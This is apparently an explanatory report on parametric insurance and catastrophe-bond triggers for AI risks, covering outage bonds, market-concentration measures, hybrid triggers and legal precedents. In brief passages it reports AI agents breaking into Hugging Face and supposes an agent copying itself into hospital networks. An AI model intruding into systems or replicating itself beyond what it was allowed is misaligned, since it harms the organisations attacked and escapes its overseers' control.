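The Bureau of Labor Statistics published no unemployment rate for October 2025. It was the first time the Labor Department had failed to publish one, according to The Washington Times (2025). The federal government had shut down on 1 October for lack of funding and did not reopen until after 12 November, so nobody conducted the October household survey, and the Bureau did not collect the answers later. September's figures, which had already been gathered, came out almost seven weeks late, on 20 November.

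The shutdown also affected the figures around the gap. Only 64.0% of households responded in November, the lowest share on record, and the change needed for statistical significance rose to 0.26 points. The Bureau could not produce a fourth-quarter estimate, and its 2025 average covers only eleven months.

Suppose a contract had used a three-month average with a threshold of 6.5%, and unemployment had been 6.8% in September, 6.6% in November and 6.3% in December. The average for the last quarter depends on how the calculation agent treats the missing month:

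| Treatment of October | Average, October to December | Trigger at 6.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it out | 6.45% | Does not fire |
| Repeat September's figure | 6.57% | Fires |
| Take the midpoint of September and November | 6.53% | Fires |

Missing figures are a bigger problem for a duration trigger, because the parties would argue over whether a missing month breaks a six-month run. The simplest rule is probably to pause the count until the next published figure and extend the contract by the number of months missed, so that the cover does not expire because of a government shutdown.

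For buyers who could not wait that long, the contract could name a backup source, such as state records of benefit claims or private payroll data, and set out in advance how to convert its figures to the official measure. Neither source is a perfect substitute, because many unemployed people never claim benefits and payroll records don't show whether someone without a job is looking for one. Mills also suggests using other public and private data to check the Bureau's figures, partly because he accepts that politicians may interfere with them.

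## Writing a trigger on how concentrated AI development is

A contract on the concentration of AI development could be designed to cover either of two losses. One is correlated failure, in which thousands of businesses rely on the same model and a fault in it harms them at once. The other occurs when a few companies accumulate wealth or power, leaving everyone else poorer or with less say over the technology.

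Concentration of profits and exposure to a shared flaw need separate measurements. Suppose ten companies sell services built on a single freely available model. They share the profits, but one flaw could stop all ten. Now suppose one company sells ten models that it trained separately. A flaw might stop only one model, but the company's owners collect all the profits. A trigger based on a low count of companies would fire only in the second case, and one based on a low count of models would fire only in the first.

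### Four measures and the data behind them

The parties could choose among four measures:

- The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) adds up the squares of all firms' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a hundred equal firms score 100.
- The largest firm's share is simpler, but it ignores how the rest of the market is divided.
- The share of computing power is the fraction of the world's AI computing capacity that one firm controls.
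- The lead is the time between the best developer reaching some level of ability and its closest rival reaching it.

For the first two, the contract has to define the market, because a company with a cheap model might handle 60% of all requests to AI models but collect 20% of the revenue. Requests are the better basis for a contract on correlated failure, and revenue is the better basis for a contract on wealth.

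The data are much poorer than for unemployment, because there is no official monthly series of AI market shares. Trout and colleagues report that three providers together hold more than 80% of the market, but an HHI can't be calculated from a combined share. If the three split 80% equally and the other firms are all tiny, the HHI is 3 × (80/3)², or about 2,133, the lowest possible value. If one of the three has nearly all of the 80%, the HHI is close to 6,400. A trigger at 2,500 might therefore already have fired, and the published figure isn't enough to determine whether it has.

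Computing power is easier to observe in one respect, because data centres are large and use a lot of electricity. Epoch AI publishes estimates of the capacity of the biggest ones. Synergy Research Group tracks spending on cloud infrastructure, which it put at $129 billion for the first quarter of 2026, according to AIG (2026), but that figure also includes spending on ordinary websites and data storage.

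A contract on computing power also has to state whether the owner or the user of a rented chip controls it. Suppose a cloud company owns 50% of the world's AI chips. It rents out enough of them to give one developer the use of 30% of the world's chips, and uses the remaining 20% itself. A trigger set at 40% would fire only if the contract counts chips by owner.

The lead has to be measured with capability scores, so it has the same problems with versions, harnesses and unreleased models. Also, nobody knows how long a lead is until a rival catches up. A contract can avoid this second problem by triggering as soon as twelve months have passed without any rival matching the leader's score. Unlike market share, the lead can be used to identify a developer that sells nothing. A company that kept its best model for its own use would have 0% of deployments, even if the model gave it a decisive advantage.

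### How a restructuring can switch the trigger off

Suppose five providers have 40%, 30%, 15%, 10% and 5% of deployments. The HHI is 1,600 + 900 + 225 + 100 + 25, or 2,850, so a trigger at 2,500 fires. If the largest provider splits into two equal companies, its part of the sum falls from 1,600 to 800 and the HHI falls to 2,050. The trigger no longer fires, although both new companies may still rent out the same model to the same customers.

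| Market | HHI | Trigger at 2,500 | Deployments that one faulty model could stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five providers, each with its own model | 2,850 | Fires | 40% |
| The largest splits, and each half trains its own model | 2,050 | Does not fire | 30% |
| The largest splits, and both halves keep the same model | 2,050 | Does not fire | 40% |
| The two smallest merge and keep both models | 2,950 | Fires | 40% |

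How a contract should calculate shares depends on the loss it covers. A contract on correlated failure should calculate them by model, so that splitting a company doesn't change the measured concentration until the two halves use different models. The parties would then have to agree on what counts as a different model, since two products adapted from the same base model may share its flaws. A contract on the concentration of wealth should calculate shares by ultimate owner, because the old shareholders may still own both halves after a split.

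### Why concentration is more useful for setting the price

Concentration usually builds gradually, and nobody suffers a loss on the day the HHI goes from 2,499 to 2,501. A merger can raise the HHI sharply overnight, but customers still have the same models the next day.

The index can also fall just when the damage occurs. Suppose the provider with a 40% share loses half its customers after a serious failure, and the other four gain five percentage points each. The shares become 20%, 35%, 20%, 15% and 10%, and the HHI drops from 2,850 to 2,350. If the contract used the index value from after the failure, the lower concentration would mean no payout.

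What the HHI can measure is how unevenly losses from shared failures fall across the years. Let each provider have a fraction s of deployments and a chance q of failing in a given year, with failures independent of one another. The expected fraction of deployments lost is q, however concentrated the market is. The variance is

q(1 − q) × HHI / 10,000.

If q is 1%, splitting the largest of the five firms into two independent providers leaves the expected loss at 1% of deployments but lowers the standard deviation from about 5.3% of deployments to about 4.5%. A seller in the more concentrated market therefore has to hold more capital for its worst year.

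The formula probably understates the danger, because providers may not fail independently. If a provider with 40% of deployments failed and all its customers switched to the remaining providers, traffic to those providers would rise by two-thirds, and some might fail too. But large providers may be able to afford better security than small ones, so a less concentrated market could have more but smaller failures.

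These properties make concentration better suited to adjusting a premium than to triggering a $100 million payout. A seller could charge more when the HHI, calculated by model, rises. Concentration could also determine the size of a payout that something else triggers. For instance, a contract with a $100 million limit could pay $40 million if the model that failed had 40% of deployments before the failure.

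Even accurate market shares could mislead an individual insurer. If 70% of its policyholders use a model that has only 20% of the market, a failure of that model would hurt the insurer far more than the market figures suggest. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers track AI exposure across their own portfolios and work with model providers to learn what their policyholders use. This data would be a better basis for scaling that insurer's cover.

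### Paying when the shared system fails

The alternative is to make the failure itself the trigger. If one model's failure produced claims at many insurers, they would all turn to their reinsurers at the same time. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses from such failures for now. That would leave the losses uninsured, though another kind of contract might cover them.

Reinsurers have already bought this kind of protection for cloud computing. In 2024 Hannover Re sponsored Cumulus Re, the first catastrophe bond to cover a sustained cloud outage and the first cyber catastrophe bond in Artemis' directory with a parametric trigger, according to Artemis' *Hannover Re sponsors $13.75m Cumulus Re cloud outage catastrophe bond*. The bond protected Hannover Re against an outage that caused claims under many of the cyber policies it reinsured. It would pay if specified services from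 named providers in certain US regions were down for longer than a waiting period. Parametrix, a company that monitors cloud services, modelled the risk and acted as calculation agent.

Hannover Re has renewed the bond twice, each time for a year. The second issue was $20 million, as Insurance Journal's *Hannover Re Renews Cloud Outage Catastrophe Bond, Structured by Parametrix* (2025) reported. The third, of $35 million, covers specified regions of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud in the United States and the European Union, according to Parametrix's *Cumulus Re cat bond renews 75% larger* (2026). The bond sorts the regions into three tiers by potential exposure, each with its own payout formula. This use of concentration works well because the number of customers in a region affects the size of a payment but can't trigger a payment.

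Artemis' *Cumulus Re (Series 2026-1)* (2026) gives the waiting period for the first two issues as more than 24 hours. The third issue has a different waiting period, which Hannover Re has not made public. Investors paid 93% of face value for notes that pay no interest and return the full amount on 14 April 2027 if no outage triggers them. If the discount is their entire return and they could have earned 4% on a safe asset, they would break even with an expected loss of about 3% of the principal. Investors normally want a reward for taking risk, so they probably expected to lose less than that.

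### Two outages that tested the trigger

On 20 October 2025, a fault in AWS's largest region disrupted thousands of companies. Amazon took almost 15 hours to restore everything, but services were completely unavailable for only about 2.5 hours, according to Artemis' *Amazon AWS outage not a catastrophe for parametric cyber* (2025). Amazon's repairs then greatly reduced the impact for more than half of the users in the region. The bond has severity thresholds for each service and a waiting period, so a long but partial disruption may not trigger a payout. Parametrix later confirmed that the bond had not paid out in its first two years.

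Some smaller parametric policies did pay after the same outage. Parametrix told brokers within 24 hours which clients were affected, according to Artemis' *Parametrix pays claims swiftly after AWS outage triggers parametric policies* (2025). It aimed to pay within two weeks of a client confirming its loss. AIG's newer cloud policy, also designed with Parametrix, has a two-hour waiting period. A shop that can't take orders needs such cover, but a reinsurer wants protection only when many of these claims arrive together.

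The bond was probably right not to pay. The risk modelling firm CyberCube estimated insured losses from the AWS outage at $38 million to $581 million, well short of a catastrophe for the industry. Mican points out in *What recent cyber incidents really taught us about cyber catastrophe risk* that a famous victim or a dramatic headline does not mean large insured losses, which also depend on how much each business needs the failed system. But Cumulus Re has so far shown only that it can avoid false payouts, not that it would pay in a real catastrophe.

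The Microsoft 365 outage of 12–14 November 2026 was a harder case. Email failed first, and then Teams, SharePoint and the AI assistant Copilot became slow or unavailable across 74 countries, for roughly 36 hours in total, according to the law firm Bracewell's *You Haven't Got Mail* (2026). That is longer than the 24 hours in the earlier Cumulus Re bonds, but the published description of the current bond names Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, rather than its office software. A 36-hour failure at one of the three covered companies may therefore fall outside the trigger, depending on an unpublished list of services.

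Even the length of the outage depends on the source. Infobae's *Las aseguradoras calculan pérdidas de hasta USD 500 millones* (2026) relays an account with different start and end times, which puts it at about 30 hours. A contract with a 32-hour waiting period would have paid under only one of the two accounts. This is a good reason to name a calculation agent that takes its own measurements, as Cumulus Re does, instead of relying on the provider's status page or the press.

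The losses were again modest for the insurance industry. *Microsoft 365 outage losses expected well-below cyber cat bond attachments* (Willard, 2026) gives a range of $100 million to $1 billion, too low for cyber catastrophe bonds to start paying. Even the low end is nearly three times Cumulus Re's entire $35 million. Cumulus Re shows that investors will accept a trigger on shared failure, but not that they would fund a bond large enough for an AI catastrophe.

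Microsoft blamed a software defect in a networking gateway, combined with a surge in traffic and a temporary loss of servers. As servers stopped responding, traffic moved to the remaining ones until more than 80% had failed, and partitions meant to contain such a failure did not work. Copilot was disrupted without any reported fault in an AI model. The cause matters for AI contracts because the market shares of model developers would not have revealed this dependence. Businesses using different models can still rely on the same gateway or cloud region.

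### Adapting the outage trigger to AI models

A contract for AI could copy the structure of Cumulus Re and pay, for example, when a listed developer's models fail to answer more than half of an independent monitor's test requests for 24 hours. The contract would have to specify whether a deliberate shutdown counts. A developer that switches off a dangerous model may cause its customers the same loss as an accidental outage would, and a buyer insuring against lost business would want both covered.

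The main weakness of this trigger is that an AI model can do damage while it is running normally. Leung and colleagues mention EchoLeak, a reported vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that an attacker could exploit without the victim clicking on anything. A monitor that only checked whether Copilot replied would have found nothing wrong. Such a monitor would also miss a faulty update that makes a model give bad medical advice or approve fraudulent payments.

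The monitor could also send a fixed set of questions with known answers every hour, and the contract could pay if the error rate rose above an agreed level for long enough. This would catch a general decline in quality, but it would probably miss a hidden vulnerability or an error that appears only in unusual cases. For those failures, the contract would also need a damage assessment.

Customers can also switch models more easily than they can move all their data to another cloud. If most businesses could change provider within an hour, a day-long failure might cause little loss, and most of the payout would be for losses that never happened. A hospital whose software works with only one model would still have to wait for service to return. The severity threshold should therefore depend on how many customers have a working substitute, which the parties would have to test before signing.

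### The windfall clause

An outage trigger does not address the concentration of wealth, which a firm's profits measure more directly than its market share does. *The Windfall Clause*, a report with Cullen O'Keefe as lead author, proposes that AI firms commit in advance to donate a significant part of any extremely large profits they make from transformative AI. O'Keefe describes the clause in the Future of Life Institute's *Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause with Cullen O'Keefe* as a contractual commitment to donate to causes that benefit everyone, starting when a firm's profits exceed 1% of gross world product, the combined output of all countries.

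This line is deliberately high. In a talk on *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe says that such profits would be in the trillions of dollars a year, more than he would expect an AI developer to make without a fundamental breakthrough. Suppose world output is $120 trillion, so the 1% line is $1.2 trillion, and a firm has promised 20% of any profit above it. If the firm makes a profit of $1.7 trillion, it is $500 billion over the line and owes $100 billion.

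The clause differs from ordinary insurance because nobody pays a premium and no investor puts up collateral. Its advantage over a catastrophe bond is that the money comes from the event itself, so the amount available grows with the windfall. A firm may also be willing to sign while it still thinks it is unlikely to have to pay. The drawback is that beneficiaries have to rely on the firm's promise. A company earning more than a trillion dollars a year could afford to pay, but it could also afford a long court fight over the contract.

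Under a trigger based on profit as a share of world output, a company with 90% of a small market would owe nothing, while one with 30% of an enormous market might owe a great deal. Such a trigger suits a contract on wealth better than one based on market share, since dominating a small market does not make a company rich on a global scale.

A firm could still avoid paying by restructuring. If the firm in the example split into two equal companies, each would earn $850 billion and neither would owe anything, unless the contract added up the profits of companies with the same owners. The measure also doesn't capture a windfall shared among several firms. Ten unrelated companies earning $1 trillion each would together take more than 8% of world output, yet all ten would be below the threshold. A contract that insures against inequality could instead use the industry's combined profits, with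 each firm paying in proportion to its share.

Profits are also a poor measure of power. A developer that spends all its income on chips and research may report no profit while its advantage over its rivals grows. The size of its lead or its share of computing power would be a better warning. It is hard to say, though, what sum would compensate the public for having less influence over AI. The payout might be more useful to a public body that funds independent research and computing capacity than to individual claimants.

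## Combining measured triggers with an assessment of the damage

A trigger based only on test scores, unemployment or outages can fire even when nobody has suffered a covered loss. Asking someone to assess the damage prevents many of these false payouts, but it takes time, and assessors make mistakes too.

A hybrid trigger combines a measured trigger with an assessment of the damage. For example, a contract with a $100 million limit might cover the hospitals in one region against AI-assisted cyberattacks. A monitoring firm checks the hospitals' computer systems every hour, and the measured trigger is met when a fifth of them have been offline for 24 hours. A panel of experts decides whether an AI-assisted attack caused at least $500 million of damage. The parties still have to agree how the measurement and the panel's finding together determine the payout.

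### Five ways to combine conditions

The strictest rule requires every condition to be met, so payment has to wait for whichever takes longest. Each extra condition also makes the contract more likely not to pay after a catastrophe. If a contract has seven conditions and each holds in 95% of catastrophes, independently of the others, all seven hold in only about 70%.

A contract can instead pay when any one condition is met. It then pays early and rarely misses a catastrophe, but it makes a false payout whenever any condition is met without a catastrophe.

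Requiring a set number of several triggers to be met is a compromise. The hospital contract could add a count of ambulances sent to other regions, and pay when any two of the outage reading, the ambulance count and the panel's finding indicate a catastrophe. A broken sensor or a slow panel alone could then neither cause a payment nor block it.

A weighted score lets strong evidence on one condition make up for weak evidence on another. Each piece of evidence can be weighted by how much more often it appears in a catastrophe than in other years. If the outage reading meets its trigger in 90% of catastrophes and 10% of other years, the ratio is 9. If the panel confirms damage in 80% of catastrophes and 2% of other years, the ratio is 40. If their errors are independent, the ratios multiply, so the score adds their natural logarithms, which are 2.2 points for the reading and 3.7 for the panel.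 A condition that isn't met subtracts points. No other rule using the same evidence would then miss fewer catastrophes at the same rate of false payouts. But the weights depend on error rates that nobody knows for AI, and a buyer would struggle to check them.

A staged payout releases an advance when the measured trigger is met and the balance after the damage assessment. It gets some money to the hospitals quickly without making the whole limit depend on one measurement. It also suits a buyer who wants to spend part of the money on prevention.

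### What each rule costs

Suppose a covered catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening each year. The outage reading fires in 90% of catastrophes and in 10% of other years, for instance when a faulty software update takes hospitals offline. The panel confirms 80% of catastrophes and wrongly confirms a catastrophe in 2% of other years. For now, assume these errors are independent.

In 10,000 such years there would be 100 catastrophes. The reading alone would trigger payouts in 90 of them and in 990 of the 9,900 other years, so only 90 of the 1,080 payouts, or 8%, would be for catastrophes. If the contract also required the panel's confirmation, it would pay in 72 catastrophes and about 20 other years. Most payouts would then be for catastrophes, but the hospitals would receive nothing in the other 28 catastrophes.

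| Rule | Chance of a payout each year | Payouts that are right | Catastrophes missed | Average yearly payout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading alone | 10.8% | 8% | 10% | $10.8m |
| Panel alone | 2.8% | 29% | 20% | $2.8m |
| Both | 0.9% | 78% | 28% | $0.9m |
| Either | 12.7% | 8% | 2% | $12.7m |
| Any two of three | 2.3% | 41% | 5% | $2.3m |

The last row optimistically assumes that the ambulance count has the same error rates as the outage reading and that their errors are independent. If the count always agreed with the reading, perhaps because both relied on the same hospital network, the rule would pay in the same years as the reading alone.

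Now let the contract pay 20% of the limit when the reading fires and the rest if the panel agrees. The average yearly payout, as a share of the limit, is

20% × 10.8% + 80% × 0.9% = 2.9%,

or $2.9 million. In a catastrophe, the hospitals have a 72% chance of receiving the full $100 million, an 18% chance of receiving only $20 million, and a 10% chance of receiving nothing. The advance costs about $2 million a year more than simply requiring both conditions, and nearly all of that goes on false alarms. It is probably worth the money for a hospital, but not for a developer, which can afford to wait.

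False alarms also use up some of the cover. There is a 27% chance that a three-year bond pays at least one advance in a year without a catastrophe, which leaves $80 million or less for a later catastrophe. The contract should state whether the sponsor has to replace the money.

These figures depend heavily on how rare catastrophes are. If the yearly chance of one is 0.1% instead of 1%, only 26% of payouts are correct, even when the contract requires both conditions.

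### When the reading and the panel make the same mistakes

The panel will know that the measured trigger has been met, and it may rely on the same outage logs as the measurement. It would then tend to make mistakes in the same years that the measurement is wrong.

| Overlap between the errors | Chance of a payout each year | Payouts that are right | Catastrophes missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond chance | 0.9% | 78% | 28% |
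| Half of the panel's false confirmations coincide with a false reading | 1.7% | 42% | 28% |
| As much as possible | 2.8% | 29% | 20% |

With the greatest possible overlap, the reading has fired whenever the panel confirms, so requiring both gives the same results as using the panel alone. The buyer misses fewer catastrophes because the two conditions fail in the same catastrophes instead of different ones. But the contract makes ten times as many false payouts, and the average annual cost of the staged version rises from $2.9 million to $4.4 million.

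A seller who multiplies the two error rates will therefore set the price too low. The parties can reduce the overlap by giving the panel evidence that the monitoring firm does not use, such as patient records, repair bills and forensic analysis of the malware.

### Holding the money until a court rules

Reti and Weil suggest a two-stage design. When a monitor detects a specified technical failure, the bond's collateral goes into escrow, where neither side can draw on it. Victims receive it after a court has confirmed liability. A false reading then delays the return of investors' principal, but they don't lose it. The money also stays in escrow during the lawsuit, which could easily outlast a three-year bond.

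Victims still have to wait for the court, and the delay is expensive. Suppose a lawsuit ties up $100 million for three years longer than planned, and investors want the 6.5 percentage points a year they were earning on ordinary catastrophe bonds in early 2026. Holding the money then costs $19.5 million each time. If the measured trigger is met in 10.8% of years and false alarms take as long to resolve as real ones, these delays cost an average of $2.1 million a year. That is more than twice the average payout of $0.9 million a year under a contract that requires both conditions. A clause that returned the money to investors if nobody sued within a year would remove much of this cost.

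A developer may also not be liable for the damage its model is used to cause. If criminals attacked hospitals with a stolen copy of a model, the damage could be enormous, but a court might decide that the developer was not at fault. The money would then go back to the investors, with nothing paid to the hospitals. The escrow design therefore suits a bond that covers a developer's legal liability much better than one meant to help victims regardless of who is at fault.

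### SingularityShield's two conditions

A policy for workers can use simpler proof than an expert panel's assessment. Artemis' *Artificial intelligence taken your job?* describes SingularityShield, a policy announced by the start-up Singularity that would pay only if two conditions are met. The company's AI-Displacement Risk Index has to pass an agreed threshold, and the worker has to lose the job involuntarily, with a separation notice as evidence. The policy would then pay up to half of the worker's net pay each payday, for a term of 3, 6 or 12 months agreed in advance. Someone who takes home $4,000 a month could receive up to $24,000 over 12 months.

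The index draws on company filings, transcripts of earnings calls, official data and market signals, and Singularity says it publishes the weightings. Checking a separation notice takes very little time. But a worker can meet both conditions without having lost the job to AI. For example, an accountant laid off because her firm lost its largest client would qualify if the index for accountants happened to be high. The conditions would also exclude an accountant who lost her job to software a month before the index crossed the threshold.

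The index might also stop filtering claims. If automation pushes it over the threshold and keeps it there, every later layoff in the occupation qualifies, and the policy turns into ordinary unemployment insurance. The seller would have to price this in from the start.

Artemis said the policy had launched, initially for knowledge workers in Britain and the United States. But Singularity didn't name any insurers and said only that it would work with insurers, for example at Lloyd's of London. The announcement is therefore not evidence that any worker has held a policy.

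### The World Bank's pandemic bonds

The World Bank's pandemic bonds illustrate the delay that comes from requiring every condition. The bank issued them in 2017, after the 2014 Ebola crisis had shown how hard it was to raise international money quickly. Together with similar contracts called swaps, they provided up to $425 million of cover for the world's poorest countries. According to the World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020), a payout for a coronavirus required all of these:

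- a running total of at least 250 cases;
- at least 250 deaths in the developing countries that the bank lends to;
- at least 12 weeks since the start of the outbreak;
- laboratory confirmation of more than 20% of the cases;
- at least 20 deaths in each of two or more countries;
- exponential growth in cases in those developing countries.

Euromoney (2020) reported that the COVID-19 outbreak officially started on 31 December 2019, so the 12-week condition ruled out any payment before 24 March. Two days earlier, the World Health Organization had counted 292,142 cases in 187 countries. According to Artemis, the outbreak had far exceeded many of the thresholds by the time it met the last one, which was for growth.

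The first growth test in April failed. The next one succeeded, but the calculation agent, AIR Worldwide, needed data from two successive weeks, so it could not report until mid-April that cases had met the condition on 31 March. On 27 April the facility's steering body divided $195.84 million among 64 countries. They had received all of it by 30 September, nine months after the outbreak began.

The bank points out that the poorest countries had only 0.62% of the world's reported cases when the bonds paid. This is weak evidence that the money came early, since countries that do little testing report few cases. The bonds still turned out to be a good purchase. Donors had paid $107.2 million in premiums, and Meenan notes in *The future of pandemic financing* that the payout exceeded all the public money invested in the facility.

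Every condition for the payout was a number, so human judgement did not cause the delay. The facility also had a separate cash fund, from which its steering body could approve payments. That fund sent $61.4 million to fight Ebola in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2018 and 2019, and the transfers took only days after approval. A committee with cash available can evidently pay sooner than a scheme that must wait for many measured conditions to be met.

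The list was long partly because the bank had to satisfy investors. Insurance Journal's *Why World Bank's Controversial Pandemic Bonds Didn't Function as Hoped* (2020) describes how the 386-page prospectus balanced investors' wish for a long stream of interest against the need to get money to countries quickly. Investors in an AI bond would probably ask for extra conditions too. A growth condition would be especially harmful in the hospital contract, because an attack that disabled every hospital on the first day could not spread any further and so would not meet the condition.

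*Financial Resilience to Pandemics through Social Reinsurance* (Boado-Penas, Eisenberg and colleagues, 2026) proposes a staged alternative. A government would receive a guaranteed sum as soon as the outbreak met the trigger. Later payments would depend on how the country's infections compared with a benchmark curve based on the early waves in similar countries. The benchmark is meant to limit moral hazard, since a government's policies affect how fast a disease spreads.

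A hospital contract could likewise make later instalments depend on how quickly each hospital restored its systems compared with similar hospitals. This would reward hospitals that keep good backups, but it could deny those payments to the hospitals with the worst damage. The benchmark would be fairer if the panel could excuse a slow recovery caused by an unusually destructive attack.

### The nuclear test after Three Mile Island

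American nuclear law has a trigger that requires both a measured release of radiation and damage. If the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) declares an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", victims don't have to prove negligence, but they still have to prove their injury, what it cost them, and that the accident caused it. eCFR's *Extraordinary Nuclear Occurrences*, part of the online edition of the federal regulations, lists the thresholds. The measured test includes a dose of more than 20 rem to the whole body of someone outside the plant. Ways to meet the damage test include $5 million of total damage, or the death or hospitalisation of five people from exposure within 30 days.

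The reactor accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania began on 28 March 1979. According to NRC (1980), the largest dose anyone received was probably about 75 millirem, less than 1% of the whole-body threshold. NRC staff also calculated the dose for a hypothetical person who kept moving to wherever the radiation was strongest. Even these upper estimates were generally about a tenth of the thresholds, so the Commission ruled that the event was not extraordinary.

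The measured test still required judgement. The regulation counts doses that people "could have been" exposed to. Lawyers for the victims argued that a child who stayed downwind at the edge of the site for all 43 days of the iodine release would have received a thyroid dose that met the threshold. The Commission rejected this as unrealistic. An AI contract that covered damage an agent "could have caused" would lead to the same kind of argument.

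The Commission made no finding on damage. Residents claimed for mental suffering, lost business and lower property values, and the Commission thought these losses could be measured only through long litigation. It was also unclear whether Congress had meant to count losses caused by fear and evacuation rather than by radiation itself.

By 2000, victims had received more than $70 million for those losses, mostly for evacuation costs, according to the NRC's *Criteria for an Extraordinary Nuclear Occurrence* (2000). That is 14 times the $5 million threshold, although the NRC never ruled on how much of it counted toward the threshold. The regulation is based on the assumption that serious damage is extremely unlikely unless the radiation has also passed its own threshold. Three Mile Island undermined that assumption, because people lost money by avoiding the radiation.

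The same thing could happen with AI. If a developer announced that an agent had copied itself into hospital networks, hospitals might shut down their systems for a week even if the agent never damaged a file. A contract that required both damage and a measured intrusion of a certain size could pay nothing for that loss. The contract should state whether it covers the cost of reasonable precautions.

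The process was also slow. If the NRC cannot decide within seven days of learning about an event, it asks the public for information. If another 90 days pass without a decision, the event does not qualify unless the NRC extends the period. After Three Mile Island, the NRC published the notice on 23 July 1979 and ruled almost nine months later, more than a year after the accident. It then considered simpler criteria, including a single test based on the release alone. In 2000 it dropped them all, partly because the law requires findings on both release and damage, and it rejected a petition that had been pending since 1979.

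Missing the trigger did less harm than it would have in a catastrophe bond, because victims could still claim against the plant's insurance. The declaration would only have made their lawsuits easier. An AI scheme could copy this feature. A public fund could pay ordinary claims after the usual investigation, and a measured trigger could remove the need to prove that a developer was careless. A faulty reading would then affect what victims had to prove, but would not by itself decide whether they were paid.

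### Certifying terrorist attacks

Under the federal terrorism insurance programme, the government shares losses only after the Treasury Secretary certifies that an act of terrorism has occurred. GAO's *Terrorism Risk Insurance* (2020), a report by Congress's audit office, describes two conditions for certification. The act must have been part of an effort to coerce the American public or government, and it must have caused at least $5 million of insured losses. The Secretary must also consult the Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security.

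No Treasury Secretary has ever certified an attack under the federal terrorism insurance backstop (Hemenway, 2026). The closest case was the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing. Insurers regarded it as plainly a terrorist attack, but the Treasury never told them whether it was reviewing the event or why it had not certified it. Claims appeared to be below $5 million (Insurance Journal, 2014), which would explain the lack of certification. Yet it remained unclear whether the bombing had failed the loss test or the intent test (Claims Journal, 2023).

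Most of the insurers that GAO interviewed said that another such silence could leave them unsure whether to pay claims and put them in breach of state law or their own policies. GAO also found that the Department of Homeland Security and the Treasury had different understandings of the Department's role in the consultation. A contractor has to open the online claims system within seven days of the Secretary's decision, but in 2014 the law set no deadline for the decision itself.

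A bill the House passed in June 2026 would address part of this problem by requiring a public notice within 30 days of the start of a certification review (Legal Newsline, 2026, *House passes bill for insurers against acts of terrorism*). Insurers would learn that a review had begun, but the notice requirement would not force the Secretary to begin one. The bill would also raise the loss threshold to $10 million starting in 2029. The Senate passed its own version in September, but the two differ on key thresholds, so Congress still had to reconcile them (Rosanes, 2026, *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution*).

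The intent test would work badly for AI. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were not acting for a person who wanted to coerce the public, so even a far more destructive attack of that kind would not meet the test. After an attack by criminals, investigators might need years to establish the motive, which makes no difference to a hospital's losses. Coverage under an AI contract should depend only on what happened and how much damage it did.

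### Who could assess the damage, and how fast

| Assessor | What it could judge well | Likely speed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court | Whether a particular developer is liable | Years | Needs a defendant |
| Government official | Whether a national emergency has occurred | Days, or never without a deadline | Political pressure |
| Insurers, reporting jointly | The size of insured losses | Weeks for a first estimate | Misses losses that policies exclude |
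| Standing expert panel | Whether AI contributed to the attack | Months | Depends on access to technical evidence |

No single assessor is good at judging both the cause and the cost, so a contract could give each task to a different assessor. Insurers already practise estimating the cost of unfamiliar disasters in the Treasury's annual terrorism exercise. Carpenter and colleagues report that at least 90% of the relevant insurers respond, an outside firm combines their answers, and the whole programme costs between $4 million and $7 million a year. After the Boston bombing, risk managers urged the Treasury to use insurers' own loss figures. An AI version of the exercise could give insurers a common reporting form before a disaster.

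The expert panel would add the uninsured losses shown in hospital accounts and decide what part AI had played. It would need forensic specialists, a right to see the developer's logs, and members with no stake in the outcome. The parties should appoint the panel when they sign the contract, because after an attack they would argue over who should serve on it.

The panel also needs a timetable. For the hospital contract, it might look like this:

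| Days after the reading fires | Step |
|---|---|
| 7 | The hospitals receive the $20m advance |
| 30 | Insurers and hospitals send in their first loss figures |
| 60 | The panel publishes a draft finding, and both sides can reply |
| 90 | The panel decides, and the $80m balance is due if it confirms the damage |
| 150 | Final deadline if the panel has extended its work once |

The contract has to specify what happens if the panel misses the final deadline. Under the nuclear rule, a missed deadline counts as a no, which would give the seller of an AI contract a reason to slow the panel down. The buyer would have a reason to do the same if a missed deadline led to full payment. A fairer default would be to use another measurement, such as the ambulance count, to decide whether the balance is due.

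### What it means for AI to have caused the damage

Suppose criminals use an AI model to find a flaw in the hospitals' records system, but buy the passwords they need from another gang. A contract that covers any attack in which AI "was involved" would pay. But as more criminals use AI for routine work such as writing emails, that wording would come to cover almost every cyberattack. A contract that requires AI to be the sole cause would be too narrow to cover even this attack, which also needed criminals, passwords and a flaw.

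A common legal test asks whether the damage would have happened without the cause in question. The panel would have to compare the attack with an imaginary one in which the criminals had no AI. Let p₀ be the chance of success without AI and p₁ the chance with it. If AI never makes an attack less likely to succeed, the chance that it made the difference in a successful attack is

(p₁ − p₀) / p₁.

The probability that AI was decisive exceeds one half only if AI more than doubled the chance of success. If AI raised the chance from 30% to 50%, that probability is 40%, and a contract that required AI to be "more likely than not" decisive would pay nothing.

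That standard can fail badly when there are many attacks. If criminals make 1,000 such attempts, about 500 succeed, compared with 300 without AI. AI is responsible for 200 of the 500 successes, yet no single hospital's case meets the standard. The contract could instead pay in proportion, which here would release 40% of the limit. Proportional payment suits a catastrophe contract better because the contract covers the hospitals as a group. However, it depends on p₀, which nobody can observe. The panel could estimate p₀ from attacks made before criminals had capable models, but those records become less useful every year as defences change.

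Two ideas in the nuclear regulation would make the panel's job easier. First, the NRC can count damage that an accident "will probably" cause, so it does not have to wait until the full damage is known. The AI panel could use the same standard to release part of the balance early. Second, the NRC decides whether the accident was serious enough, and each victim then proves a personal loss in court. An AI panel could similarly decide once whether AI had contributed enough to the attack. The fund could then divide the money according to each hospital's recorded hours of downtime, without requiring every hospital to prove the role of AI.

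This approach works less well for gradual job losses, because there is no attack for a panel to reconstruct. The contract could instead require both a fall in the share of people aged 25 to 54 who have a job and a widening gap between occupations that are highly exposed to AI and those that are not. Requiring both would prevent many false payouts, because recessions often reduce employment without widening the gap, and the gap can widen when less exposed occupations hire faster, even if overall employment hasn't fallen.

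## Setting the thresholds, the payout scale and the price

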